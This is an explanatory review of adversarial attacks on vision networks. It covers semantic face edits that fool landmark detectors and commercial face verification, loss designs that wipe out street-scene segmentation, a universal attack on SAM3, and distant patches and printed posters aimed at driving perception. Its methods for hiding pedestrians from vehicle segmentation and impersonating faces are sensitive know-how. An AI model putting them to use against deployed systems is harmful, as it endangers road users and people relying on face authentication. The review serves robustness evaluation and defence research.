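The Out of Region figures have a more serious problem. Qiu and colleagues define the ratio as the share of landmarks predicted outside the box, which the attacker wants to increase. But the ratio falls under every attack in the table, and they mark lower values as better.

Taken literally, the definition means that adding glasses reduced the share of landmarks outside the box from 46% to 7.5%, even though the attack was meant to push landmarks out of the box.

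An earlier version of the paper has the same definition, figures and note that lower is better, but different numbers for Rotating Eyes (5.97% for glasses and 21.08% for arched eyebrows). The order of the attributes is unchanged. The code published by Qiu and colleagues lists demonstrations for face verification and street segmentation but none for landmarks, so it doesn't resolve the contradiction either.

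The numbers most plausibly count the landmarks still inside the box, because only that reading fits the stated goal. It also agrees with the direction marked as better and with the Rotating Eyes results. On this reading, about 31 of the 68 landmarks were inside the box before the attack. Adding glasses left about 5 inside, pale skin about 9 and arched eyebrows about 23.

It would also mean that more than half of the landmarks (54%) were outside the box before the attack. The attack with glasses would have moved about 26 more landmarks out, raising the share to 92%. Anyone who saw only the 92% would overestimate the attack's effect.

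Out of Region is a much looser goal than Rotating Eyes, since a landmark can leave the box in any direction, and an attack that simply scattered the landmarks would score well. Qiu and colleagues' landmark table has no column for an edit without optimisation, so it doesn't show how far ordinary edited glasses would shift FAN's output. The verification results suggest the effect would be small, but they come from a different kind of network.

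### Why glasses work better than eyebrows

The eight attributes rank in the same order for both landmark goals, even though one goal involves the eyes and the other the whole face. The verification results are similar. At a threshold that accepts one stranger in 10,000, Qiu and colleagues found that pale skin and glasses remained effective, while arched eyebrows and a slightly open mouth succeeded less than half the time.

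They attribute this to the verification networks being more robust to changes in local shape, such as the mouth, than to changes in colour or in the skin of the whole face. Another possible explanation is the way the blend works. Arching the eyebrows probably changes few features, and only slightly, so the attacker has little to blend, while adding glasses changes the area around the eyes a great deal.

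Neither explanation fits every row of the table. Rosy cheeks worked better as an attack than "young", although making a face look younger changes more of it than reddening the cheeks does. A direct test would measure how much each edit changes the feature map and compare that with the attack's success. If the size of the change explained the ranking, attackers would do best with any large edit that looked natural on a given face, and the choice of attribute would matter little.

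### Inserting a car to hide a pedestrian

For street scenes, Qiu and colleagues replaced StarGAN with a generator that produces images from label maps. The attacker edits a scene by drawing another object into its label map instead of changing an attribute list.

The attacker chooses a pedestrian in a 256 × 256 pixel picture and adds a car nearby in the label map. The encoder turns the original and edited label maps into feature maps, each with 1,024 channels of 16 × 16 numbers. As with faces, the attacker then searches for a blend of the two feature maps that makes the segmentation network fail. Qiu and colleagues attacked DRN-D-22, a convolutional network they had fine-tuned on pictures of this size.

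In one example, a car inserted to attack the leftmost pedestrian causes DRN-D-22 to stop labeling that person as a pedestrian, although they are still in the edited picture. In the other, the network labels a cyclist as a pedestrian after a car is inserted. That error is less dangerous because a vehicle should avoid both, although it might predict that the cyclist will move at walking speed.

Unlike faint noise, the edit leaves a nonexistent car in the picture, which is a drawback for the attacker. If that car is in the vehicle's path, the vehicle may brake for it and avoid hitting the pedestrian.

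### Would an ordinary car have done the same?

The pedestrian's disappearance has three possible causes. The optimised blend may have fooled the network, an ordinary car close to the person may have made it miss the person, or the generator may have redrawn the person badly, leaving a shape that a human viewer can still recognise but the network can't.

A control would separate these explanations. With every weight set to 0, the decoder draws the plain edited scene, with an ordinary car and no attack. With every weight set to 1, it redraws the original scene without the car. If DRN-D-22 found the pedestrian in both pictures and missed the pedestrian only after the optimisation, the blend would be the cause. Qiu and colleagues ran controls of this kind for face verification, but they don't describe any for the street experiment.

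In the supplement, Qiu and colleagues report a "target attack success rate" of 83.8%, plus or minus 11.2 points, on Cityscapes street scenes. This is the share of pixels whose predicted label matches the attacker's desired map, not the share of pedestrians that disappeared. They don't say how many pictures the score covers.

Suppose the pedestrian covers 2,700 of the picture's 65,536 pixels, about 4%, and the attacker's desired map differs from a correct one only at those pixels. If the attack failed completely and the network labelled every pixel correctly, its output would still match the desired map on 96% of pixels, which is higher than 83.8%.

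At 83.8%, about 10,600 pixels have a label the attacker didn't want. They could all be in the background, with the pedestrian fully erased, or they could include the entire pedestrian. The score would be the same either way, so Fischer and colleagues' separate figures for hidden and preserved pixels are much stronger evidence that pedestrians can be erased.

### How natural do the pictures look?

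To test whether attacked faces look natural, Qiu and colleagues showed 77 people an original face and an attacked one for two seconds, then asked which looked more reasonable. If the attacked faces looked as natural as the originals, people would choose them half the time.

| Attacked picture | Share of trials in which people preferred it |
|---|---|
| SemanticAdv, looser verification threshold | 45.4% |
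| SemanticAdv, strictest setting | 39.1% |
| Pixel noise, strictest setting | 30.3% |

The edits looked more natural than the noise, but at the strictest setting people still preferred the original in about six out of ten trials. The attack also became easier to see as the target became harder to fool. The noise in this comparison was visible, so the result doesn't show that edits look more natural than the faint noise used in most landmark and segmentation attacks.

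The participants judged pictures from the verification experiments, not the landmark ones. The main verification attack ran for up to 200 steps, while the landmark attack ran for up to 2,000 at the same step size. The longer search might leave more visible traces, but Qiu and colleagues don't report a user study that tested this. They also asked participants only which picture looked more reasonable. Someone who knows the person, or who has an earlier frame of the same video, could notice that glasses had suddenly appeared.

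### The strongest results concern identity, not landmarks

SemanticAdv's results in tests on other networks, commercial services and defences are often impressive, but Qiu and colleagues ran these tests only on face recognition, not on landmark detection or street segmentation.

In the transfer tests, faces edited to fool one verification network were tried on three others. When the attacker and the target used the same threshold, which accepts one stranger in 1,000, between 11% and 24% of the faces also fooled the other networks. When the attacker optimised for a stricter threshold but the target kept the looser one, between 84% and 89% did. A face that barely fools one network seldom fools another, so an attacker does better by aiming well past the threshold.

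The same approach worked on commercial services without querying them during the attack. At the looser threshold, 67.7% of the edited faces fooled Face++ and 36.5% fooled AliYun. The best noise attack reached 56.1% and 30.0%. Editing the face first and then adding noise reached only 47.5% and 20.0%, so SemanticAdv's feature blending did more than combine an edit with noise. Qiu and colleagues fooled Microsoft's Azure service with only 15.6% of the faces.

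An attack without a pixel budget could matter because, in one experiment, training against small pixel changes gave little protection against a large, smooth one. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to resist noise with ε = 8, then tested it on recognising ten people. It was right on 86.7% of clean pictures, 46.7% of pictures with noise and 10% of pictures edited with SemanticAdv. But the experiment was tiny. All of the reported accuracies are whole multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 test pictures, so the 10% probably means three correct answers.

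A detector that looks for inconsistencies between a face's attributes and its identity did no better. Qiu and colleagues report that it flagged 8% of the SemanticAdv pictures at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones.

These results are weak evidence about landmarks. A verification network reduces each face to a list of numbers, and the attacker only has to bring that list close enough to another person's, whereas a landmark detector outputs dozens of separate positions. Sun and colleagues found that their noise barely affected landmark detectors other than those it was computed for. Edited faces might or might not affect such detectors more.

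### Edits made with diffusion models

Diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps, make far more convincing edits than the older StarGAN. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* describes two ways to attack with them.

In one version, the attacker adjusts the diffusion model's internal description of the picture, or the model itself, until the target network fails. This version can also work without the target's weights. In the other, the attacker replaces part of the description with the corresponding part from another picture, using the target network's gradients to choose which part. SemanticAdv also mixes two descriptions, but the second describes the same face with one attribute changed.

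The reported success rate is about 100% in several settings on datasets of human and animal faces. The paper's main results don't cover landmark positions or street scenes, so they don't fill the gaps left by Qiu and colleagues. An attacker could in principle replace the loss with one for landmarks or label maps, as Qiu and colleagues did when they switched their attack from face verification to the landmark detector FAN.

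Generators can also redraw an entire street scene with slightly different colours and textures. This can make a segmentation network mislabel much of the image, even though a person can still easily recognise the road, cars and buildings. The method disrupts the whole segmentation map rather than removing one pedestrian from it.

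## How completely can a segmentation be destroyed?

An attack can completely destroy a normally trained network's segmentation. In a 2026 test by Matyasko and colleagues, changing pixel values by at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale cut a street-scene network's pixel accuracy from 95.3% to 0.0%. This goal is easier than erasing pedestrians or imposing a chosen map, because any wrong label counts as a success. Even so, for several years researchers used attacks too weak to show how fragile these networks are.

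### Early attacks and a mistaken belief

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, came close to total destruction at the start. They attacked networks trained on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, with a method called Dense Adversary Generation (DAG):

1. For each image, the attacker randomly picks a wrong substitute for every class. All dog pixels, for example, should become train.
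2. The attacker finds the pixels that the network still labels correctly.
3. For those pixels only, the attacker computes the gradient that lowers the score of the right class and raises the score of its substitute.
4. The attacker changes the image by a small step, at most 0.5 for any pixel value, and returns to step 2. The loop stops when no correct pixel is left or after 200 steps.

Xie and colleagues' attack reduced the mean IoU of one version of FCN from 65.5% to 4.1%, after an average of 54 steps. The remaining 4% probably comes almost entirely from background pixels, which they didn't attack. Pascal VOC counts background as one of 21 classes, so if background kept an IoU of 86% and every other class fell to zero, the mean would be 86/21, or 4.1%. The other three networks they tested also ended at about 4%, although their clean scores ranged from 48% to 67%.

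The damage came from the pattern of the perturbation, not its strength. When Xie and colleagues shuffled its rows and columns, the same network scored 65.5% again.

Arnab and colleagues then compared many segmentation networks and got less drastic results. At ε = 8, their iterative attack left two versions of FCN with 15% and 26% of their clean IoU. They recommended some networks for safety-critical uses, citing the networks' "inherent robustness".

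Later researchers disagree about what people concluded from this. Matyasko and colleagues blame the early work for a mistaken belief that segmentation networks resist attack better than image classifiers do. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) describe a narrower belief, that segmentation networks resist perturbations computed on other networks. Arnab and colleagues' recommendation compared segmentation networks with each other. Xie and colleagues' results already contradicted the broader belief.

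Arnab and colleagues' iterative attack was weak because it took few steps (ten at ε = 8 and two at ε = 1) and pushed every pixel towards the network's least likely class, which is harder than causing just any error. On Cityscapes at large budgets, a single large step did more damage than the iterative attack. A good search with many steps should do at least as well as the single step, since it can reach every image that the single step can.

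### Why the usual loss wastes effort

The third weakness is the loss. Most attacks used cross-entropy, the loss that trains the network, averaged over all pixels. For one pixel, it depends only on $p_y$, the probability that the network gives to the true class $y$:

$$L=-\log p_y,\qquad p_y=\frac{e^{u_y}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_y}=-(1-p_y)$$

Here $u_k$ is the network's score for class $k$. The attacker wants to lower $u_y$, and $1-p_y$ measures how strongly the pixel influences the next change to the image.

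Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 at one pixel and 0.01 at another. The first pixel is classified correctly, so the attacker still has to change its prediction, but its influence is only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The second is already misclassified, so pushing it further gains nothing, yet its influence is 0.99, almost ten times as large.

A few wrong pixels can therefore outweigh many right ones. If 900 pixels are like the first and 100 are like the second, the right pixels have a total influence of 90 and the wrong ones 99, so the wrong tenth of the pixels accounts for more than half of the total.

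Gu and colleagues found that as an attack on a segmentation network went on, misclassified pixels came to dominate the total loss. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, because the attack is over once its single label is wrong.

The use of cross-entropy explains only part of the early results. Gu and colleagues also ran the ordinary cross-entropy attack on a normally trained PSPNet at ε = 8, with larger steps than Arnab and colleagues had used. On Cityscapes, ten steps cut the mean IoU from 74.0% to 1.0%, and 100 steps cut it to 0.3%. With a large budget and suitable steps, even an inefficient loss destroys the segmentation. The choice of loss matters more when the budget is very small or the network has been trained to resist attacks.

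### Giving more weight to pixels that are still right

DAG had avoided the problem in 2017 by ignoring wrong pixels. Gu and colleagues argue that this goes too far, because a pixel that the attacker ignores can become right again as the image changes. Their attack, SegPGD, splits the loss in two:

$$L=\frac{1-\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{right}}L_i+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{wrong}}L_i,\qquad \lambda=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

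Here $N$ is the number of pixels, $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the total number of steps. At the first step, λ is 0 and only the correctly classified pixels count. By the last step, λ is almost 0.5, so the two groups have nearly equal weight and the attacker also tries to keep the pixels that are already misclassified from reverting.

About halfway through the attack, the weights are 0.75 for correctly classified pixels and 0.25 for misclassified ones. The pixel at 0.9 then has an influence of 0.075, and the pixel at 0.01 has 0.25. SegPGD has reduced the imbalance, but the misclassified pixel still has more than three times the influence of the correctly classified one.

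*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) replaces this abrupt split with a gradual one. It weights each pixel by the cosine similarity between the network's class probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. If the remaining probability all goes to one other class, the weight is 0.99 for the pixel with probability 0.9 for its true class and 0.01 for the pixel with probability 0.01. With those weights held fixed during the step, the influences are about 0.099 and 0.010, so the correctly classified pixel now counts about ten times as much as the other.

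Like DAG, the masked loss in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) ignores pixels that are already misclassified. It applies the full cross-entropy to the rest. Gu and colleagues objected to ignoring misclassified pixels, but the masked loss is one of the strongest attacks in recent tests. Those tests use 300 steps and adjust the step size along the way, which may give the attacker enough time to fool the network again on any pixels that return to the correct class.

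Croce and colleagues also built a version of their attack that targets mean IoU instead of pixel accuracy. An attacker can't optimise mean IoU image by image, because the benchmark calculates it over all the test images together. But a class's IoU can't exceed the share of its pixels that the network gets right, since false positives only enlarge the denominator. Lowering that share for every class therefore forces the mean IoU down. To do this, the attacker divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels its class has in the training set, so that pixels from rare classes count for more.

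Which version of the loss does more damage depends on the measure. Croce and colleagues tested both at ε = 0.5 on Pascal VOC images, using a normally trained network with a ConvNeXt-T backbone. The plain masked loss left 33.2% pixel accuracy and 13.0% mean IoU. The balanced version left higher pixel accuracy, 37.9%, but lower mean IoU, 10.1%.

### The Tsallis weight

Matyasko and colleagues' attack, TsallisPGD, lets the attacker choose which pixels to concentrate on. It uses a family of losses controlled by a number $q$:

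$$L_q=\frac{1-p_y^{\,1-q}}{1-q}$$

As $q$ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For other values, differentiating with respect to $p_y$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L_q}{\partial p_y}=-p_y^{-q}=p_y^{\,1-q}\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{p_y}\Big)$$

The last factor, $-1/p_y$, is the derivative of cross-entropy. The gradient of the new loss is therefore the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight of $p_y^{1-q}$. If $q$ is below 1, the weight shrinks as the true class becomes less likely, so pixels that are already badly misclassified lose most of their influence.

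A pixel's influence is now $p_y^{1-q}(1-p_y)$. For the same two pixels, this gives:

| $q$ | Weight at 0.9 | Weight at 0.01 | Influence at 0.9 | Influence at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| −2 | 0.73 | 0.000001 | 0.073 | 0.000001 |

At $q$ = 0.5, the two pixels count about equally. At $q$ = 0, the correctly classified pixel counts nine times as much as the misclassified one, and at $q$ = −2 the misclassified pixel hardly counts.

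Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the influence to zero gives $(1-q)/p_y=1/(1-p_y)$, so the influence is greatest where $p_y=(1-q)/(2-q)$. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels with a probability of 0.75 when $q=-2$, and on pixels with a probability of 0.5 when $q=0$. Pixels the network is almost certain about still have little influence, because the factor $1-p_y$ is close to zero.

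No single value of $q$ worked best in every test. Matyasko and colleagues tried six schedules on validation images and chose one that raises $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack. The attack first concentrates on pixels that the network classifies correctly and fairly confidently, then moves to less certain ones and finishes with ordinary cross-entropy. SegPGD similarly starts with only the correctly classified pixels and ends by weighting correct and incorrect pixels almost equally.

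### How little noise is enough?

Matyasko and colleagues compared six losses for attacking a normally trained PSPNet on Cityscapes images. Each attack ran for 300 steps and used the same method for choosing the step size, so the differences come from the losses. Each cell gives the pixel accuracy, then the mean IoU, after the attack. Without an attack, these were 95.3% and 68.6%.

| Attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
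|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.1% / 12.9% | 5.3% / 1.5% | 3.9% / 1.0% |
| SegPGD | 14.1% / 9.2% | 1.0% / 0.3% | 0.5% / 0.3% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 9.0% / 6.5% | 0.7% / 0.2% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| CosPGD | 7.9% / 5.8% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| TsallisPGD | 7.2% / 5.6% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Masked loss | 6.5% / 5.0% | 0.2% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The Jensen-Shannon attack, also from Croce and colleagues, uses a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gradient of this measure fades to zero as the network's confidence in a wrong class for a pixel grows.

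At ε = 0.25, the network still classifies three times as many pixels correctly under a cross-entropy attack as under TsallisPGD. The masked loss is slightly stronger than TsallisPGD on this network. TsallisPGD has the best average rank over all 21 combinations of dataset, network and perturbation budget, but most of those involve networks trained to resist attacks.

The smallest budget is mainly of theoretical interest. Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so if an attacker changes a value from 120 to 120.25, it returns to 120 when the file is saved. To use such a small change, the attacker would need access to the network's unrounded input. A change of 1 survives in a file, and at that budget an attack using cross-entropy leaves only 3.9% of pixels correctly classified. The better losses therefore add little for someone who wants to ruin a normally trained network's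 output. They matter most to researchers, who could otherwise think a network is robust because they tested it with a weak attack.

Combining attacks removes the last correct pixels. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* ran ten attacks on every image and kept the most damaging result. At ε = 8, this cut the pixel accuracy of normally trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks on Cityscapes from 93.1% to 0.00%. That is far worse than guessing at random among the 19 classes, which would label about 5% of pixels correctly.

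### A wrong map is not a chosen map

Low pixel accuracy doesn't prove that the pedestrians are gone from the segmentation. Even at ε = 1, where the cross-entropy attack leaves only 3.9% of pixels correctly classified, those pixels could in principle include every pedestrian.

An untargeted attacker also cannot choose what the false map contains. The loss rewards any wrong label, so the result depends on which errors the network makes most easily. The map is unlikely to look like a street, so it is much easier to reject than a map with only the pedestrians erased.

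Attackers can also control the output of the same networks, but that takes a different attack. Croce and colleagues show examples of a targeted attack at ε = 2 turning almost the whole map into grass or sky. These are individual examples, and filling a map with one class is much easier than producing a believable scene.

### Do newer networks hold up better?

PSPNet dates from 2016, so its collapse might not generalize to current networks. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 76 trained segmentation networks, including transformer designs such as SegFormer and Mask2Former and a recent convolutional one, InternImage. It used three attacks (ordinary cross-entropy, SegPGD and CosPGD), each with 20 steps. At ε = 8, almost all of the networks failed completely, with scores on Cityscapes very close to zero. The attacks did so much damage at this budget that the results couldn't be used to rank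 the networks.

Large versions of SegFormer and InternImage resisted somewhat when the attack limited the combined size of all the pixel changes instead of the largest single change. The two limits aren't directly comparable, so this resistance doesn't make those networks safe against faint noise spread over the whole image. Networks with transformer backbones also coped better with blur, snow and fog. That is useful on the road, but it gave them no protection at ε = 8.

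Networks do differ at smaller budgets. On Pascal VOC at ε = 0.25, the masked loss left the ConvNeXt-T network with 71.2% pixel accuracy in Croce and colleagues' test, while a normally trained PSPNet kept only 32.5% in Matyasko and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the experiments were separate. At ε = 1, accuracy fell to 5.9% and 0.1%, so the newer network needed somewhat more noise but still failed.

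### Models that segment whatever the user names

For promptable models such as SAM3, destroying the output means making the model miss or misplace the object the user asked for. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) did this in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* with one perturbation for all images and phrases. They needed only 100 training images.

For each candidate object, SAM3 computes the probability that the candidate matches the phrase and the probability that the named thing appears anywhere in the picture. It multiplies the two and, in this test, kept the candidate if the product was above 0.5. If both are 0.9, the product is 0.81 and SAM3 keeps the candidate. If an attack lowers the second probability to 0.5, the product falls to 0.45 and SAM3 drops the candidate, along with any other that scored the same.

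Attacking only that shared probability had little effect. Wang and colleagues measured success by average precision, a score out of 100 for finding the right objects and outlining them accurately. SAM3 scored 59.4 on clean images, averaged over five datasets. The score fell to 57.3 when the part of the loss that suppresses detections targeted only the shared probability, to 37.5 when it targeted only the match probability, and to 18.7 when it targeted the product of the two. The full attack also shrinks and displaces the outlines and disturbs the image features that SAM3 uses for every phrase. Leaving out the feature disturbance weakened the attack most.

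The effect depends sharply on the budget:

| ε | Average precision |
|---|---|
| No attack | 59.4 |
| 4 | 56.7 |
| 8 | 18.7 |
| 16 | 5.8 |

These figures don't show that SAM3 is more robust than PSPNet, even though PSPNet collapsed at ε = 1. Matyasko and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each image to attack PSPNet, whereas the attack on SAM3 used a single pattern for all images, which is much harder for the attacker.

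Old attacks can also make a new model look safe. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) argues that attacks on the original SAM don't carry over directly to SAM2, which handles video and has a different design. Wang and colleagues adapted that paper's SAM2 attack to SAM3, and it lowered the score only to 56.8. Another older method, GRAT, lowered it to 21.8, close to the result of the attack designed for SAM3. Someone who had tried only the SAM2 attack would have wrongly concluded that SAM3 was safe, the same kind of mistake that weak attacks encouraged in 2018.

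A promptable model's failure can also be harder to notice than a ruined street-scene segmentation. When the attack suppresses every candidate, SAM3 returns no outline, just as it should when the named object isn't in the picture.

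## Can the attack be confined to a distant area or printed on a surface?

In digital tests, altering only roads, buildings and other static parts of a picture made some segmentation networks relabel most vehicle and pedestrian pixels, even when the alterations were 100 pixels away. Printed patterns have achieved much less. In street tests with a poster, the errors stayed close to the poster, and nobody appears to have used a print to remove pedestrians from a segmentation map. There is even weaker evidence that a physical object can shift the landmarks a detector predicts on a face.

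### Why editing the whole image is a strong assumption

To add faint noise to every pixel of a car's camera images, an attacker must break into the vehicle's electronics. In *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) argue that someone with this access could attack the system more effectively. Such an attacker might, for example, replace the images altogether.

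An attacker who can only place objects in the scene, such as a poster, controls just a small part of the picture. The poster's apparent size, angle and lighting change as the car moves, and printers can't reproduce every colour. The attacker also can't print a new pattern for each frame, and *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* points out that noise computed for one image doesn't carry over to pictures taken from other angles or in other light. But the pattern doesn't have to be faint, because it can pass for an advertisement.

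The attacker usually doesn't control the object they want to hide. A pedestrian, for example, is unlikely to wear the pattern, so it has to work from a nearby wall or billboard.

### Relabelling cars by altering the road

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested whether changes in one part of an image can alter the labels in another. Their attack may change only static areas, such as road and buildings, and tries to give moving objects the label of the nearest background. It minimises

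$$\sum_{j\in F}\ell\big(y^{*}_j,f_j(x+M\odot\delta)\big)+\sum_{j\notin F}\ell\big(y_j,f_j(x+M\odot\delta)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, and the mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker may alter the image and 0 elsewhere. $F$ is the set of pixels whose labels should change, $y^{*}_j$ is the label the attacker wants at pixel $j$, and $y_j$ is the network's original label. The first sum pushes the vehicles and people towards background labels, and the second keeps the original labels in the rest of the map. Because $M$ is zero everywhere in $F$, the attack never alters the pixels of the objects it hides.

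Nakka and Salzmann then kept the perturbation at least a given distance from every moving object. The table shows the share of the chosen pixels that received the attacker's label.

| Network | No gap | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

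The pictures were 1024 pixels wide, so 100 pixels is about a tenth of the width. At that distance, the attack still relabelled most of the chosen pixels on PSPNet and PSANet, but none on FCN. More than 98% of the other pixels kept their labels, so the maps were probably believable.

The 90% figures are capped because the attack stopped once it had relabelled 90% of the chosen pixels. A larger gap leaves the attacker fewer pixels to alter, so some of the decline along each row comes from the smaller area rather than the distance.

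PSPNet's result also depends on how the changes are limited. When Nakka and Salzmann limited the combined size of all the changes instead of the largest single change, the success rate at 100 pixels fell to 23% on PSPNet but stayed at 66% on PSANet.

This test used 150 Cityscapes pictures in which vehicles covered at least 8% of the image. The rates therefore mostly describe large, nearby vehicles, and a small pedestrian could be easier or harder to hide.

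### How context carries the attack across the picture

FCN resisted because each of its output pixels depends mainly on a limited receptive field. In a layer with 3 × 3 filters, each output depends on a 3 × 3 block of inputs. Ten such layers extend the receptive field to 21 × 21 pixels, and the field grows faster if the network shrinks the image between layers. A change outside the receptive field can't affect the pixel's label.

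Newer designs add a context module, which gives every pixel information about the wider scene. This helps with ambiguous objects, since a grey patch is more likely to be road if there are cars around it. PSPNet's module averages features over large regions, up to the whole picture. If an attacker alters 2% of the picture and raises one feature by 50 there, the average over the whole picture rises by 1, and the module passes that change on to every pixel, however distant.

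PSANet instead learns how much each position should draw on every other position. If a pixel on a car takes 30% of its context from the altered area, the same change reaches it as 15 instead of 1. This may be why PSANet was the most vulnerable at long range. However, DANet also learns such connections and resisted better than PSPNet at 100 pixels, so the type of module doesn't fully explain the ranking.

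FCN, PSPNet, PSANet and DANet all had the same type of backbone, so the context module is the most likely cause of the differences between them. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but DRN is an exception in their results because it had the lowest clean mean IoU of the five (64%, against 66% for FCN) and was still easier to attack than FCN. DRN has a wide receptive field, so a network's vulnerability to indirect attacks seems more closely related to the size of its receptive field than to its accuracy.

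### How little does the attacker need to alter?

Nakka and Salzmann also searched for the most sensitive places to alter. Their method divides the static area into blocks of 60 × 120 pixels and adds a penalty that pushes the noise to zero in as many blocks as possible. The attacker keeps the blocks with the strongest remaining noise and recomputes the noise for those blocks alone.

Another experiment used one fixed pattern at the centre of every picture, fitted on 100 images and tested on 400. This was an untargeted attack on the whole map. The table reports both results, but with different measures. The first column gives the share of moving-object pixels that received the chosen background label, and the other two give the share of all pixels that changed label.

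| Network | Best 5% of the static area, chosen per image | Fixed pattern, 2.3% of the image | Fixed pattern, 9% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| DRN | 4.5% | 8% | 28% |
| DANet | 21% | 10% | 42% |
| PSPNet | 21% | 11% | 83% |
| PSANet | 44% | 60% | 90% |

A pattern covering 2.3% of the picture changed 60% of PSANet's labels. It changed only 11% of PSPNet's, and some of those were probably under the pattern, though Nakka and Salzmann describe PSPNet as vulnerable at this size too. Some of FCN's 18% was probably also under the pattern, since changing only the labels of the pixels it covered would already give 9%.

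They infer that a small sticker in a fixed place could remove moving objects from a network's output. None of these experiments used a sticker or tested whether the pattern still works when the angle or light changes. The attack also adds noise to the existing image, whereas a sticker would cover part of it.

### Designing a patch for many viewpoints

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that covers part of the scene. To make one that works from different positions, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, used a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of optimising the patch for one picture, the attacker optimises its average effect over many pictures and many random changes:

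$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\zeta,\eta}\Big[L\big(f(g(x,\zeta(\delta),\eta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $\zeta$ is a random change to its appearance, such as different brightness or added noise, and $\eta$ is a random position and size. The function $g$ pastes the changed patch into the picture $x$. The attack repeats these steps:

1. Take a street picture and randomly choose the patch's appearance, position and size. On Cityscapes, the size varied between 80% and 120% of the original.
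2. Paste the patch into the picture and run the network.
3. Compute how changing each of the patch's pixel values would increase the error outside the patch.
4. Add up these gradients over the pictures and update the patch.

Two extra terms in the loss favour smooth patterns and colours that a printer can reproduce.

To keep pixels that are already wrong from dominating the loss, Nesti and colleagues compute separate gradients for correctly and wrongly labelled pixels and scale both to the same length. They then weight the gradient for correct pixels by the share of pixels that are still correct, so the weight is 0.9 when 90% are correct and falls as the attack succeeds. With this loss, the patch reached nearly its full effect on ICNet after about 25 passes through the training pictures, whereas with cross-entropy it was still slowly improving after 200 passes, which took almost six hours.

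### From pasted patches to billboards

Nesti and colleagues tested their patches by pasting them into Cityscapes pictures and by displaying them on billboards in CARLA, a driving simulator. CARLA draws the billboard as part of the three-dimensional scene, with the correct perspective and lighting.

The simulator also made possible a stronger attack, which Nesti and colleagues call scene-specific. The simulator supplies the exact positions of the camera and the billboard, so the attacker can warp the patch as the camera would see it in each training picture instead of placing it at random.

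A patch of random colours also lowers mean IoU, because it hides part of the scene. The table therefore shows how much further an adversarial patch lowers it than a random one does, averaged over three networks built for live video (ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet). The Cityscapes patches covered 8.6% of the picture. The CARLA billboards measured 3.75 by 7.5 metres, and their results are averaged over three locations.

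| How the attacker optimised the patch | Pasted into Cityscapes | On a CARLA billboard |
|---|---|---|
| For one fixed position | 46 points | 0.4 points |
| For random positions and sizes | 26 points | 5 points |
| For the exact scene | – | 6 points |

The patch that did the most damage when pasted into an image did almost nothing on a billboard. Someone who tested only pasted patches would therefore choose the wrong attack and greatly overestimate its effect. Optimising over random placements reduced the effect on Cityscapes by nearly half, but some of the remaining effect carried over to the simulator.

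The averages combine very different results. The scene-specific patch lowered BiSeNet's score by 13 points at one location and by 2 at each of the others, while ICNet lost at most 4 points. PSPNet, which Nesti and colleagues tested only on Cityscapes, scored 67% with a random patch but 1% with a patch optimised over random placements. This fits Nakka and Salzmann's finding that PSPNet spreads local changes widely.

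Rossolini and colleagues then tried two patches at once. On Cityscapes, they kept the total area the same and counted only pixels outside the patches. The largest pair lowered ICNet's mean IoU to 21% and DDRNet's to 35%, compared with 43% and 53% for a single patch. Smaller pairs worked worse than a single patch on BiSeNet, so splitting the area doesn't always help. In CARLA, the scene-specific attack lowered the score by an average of 7 points with two full-size billboards, only one point more than with a single billboard, although two had twice the area.

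### A poster beside a real road

For the street test, Nesti and colleagues took 1,000 pictures with a dashboard camera while driving through their city. They optimised a patch against ICNet over random placements, printed it as a 1-by-2-metre poster and filmed it from an approaching car. The poster changed a sizeable area of the segmentation map, while a printed random pattern didn't. Parts of the picture far from the poster kept their labels. The effect grew as the car came closer.

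Rossolini and colleagues had no human annotations for the video, so they measured the effect in each frame by covering the poster with white pixels in a copy and comparing the two segmentation maps outside the poster. In the earlier frames, when the poster was further away, fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster changed. The last frames showed more damage.

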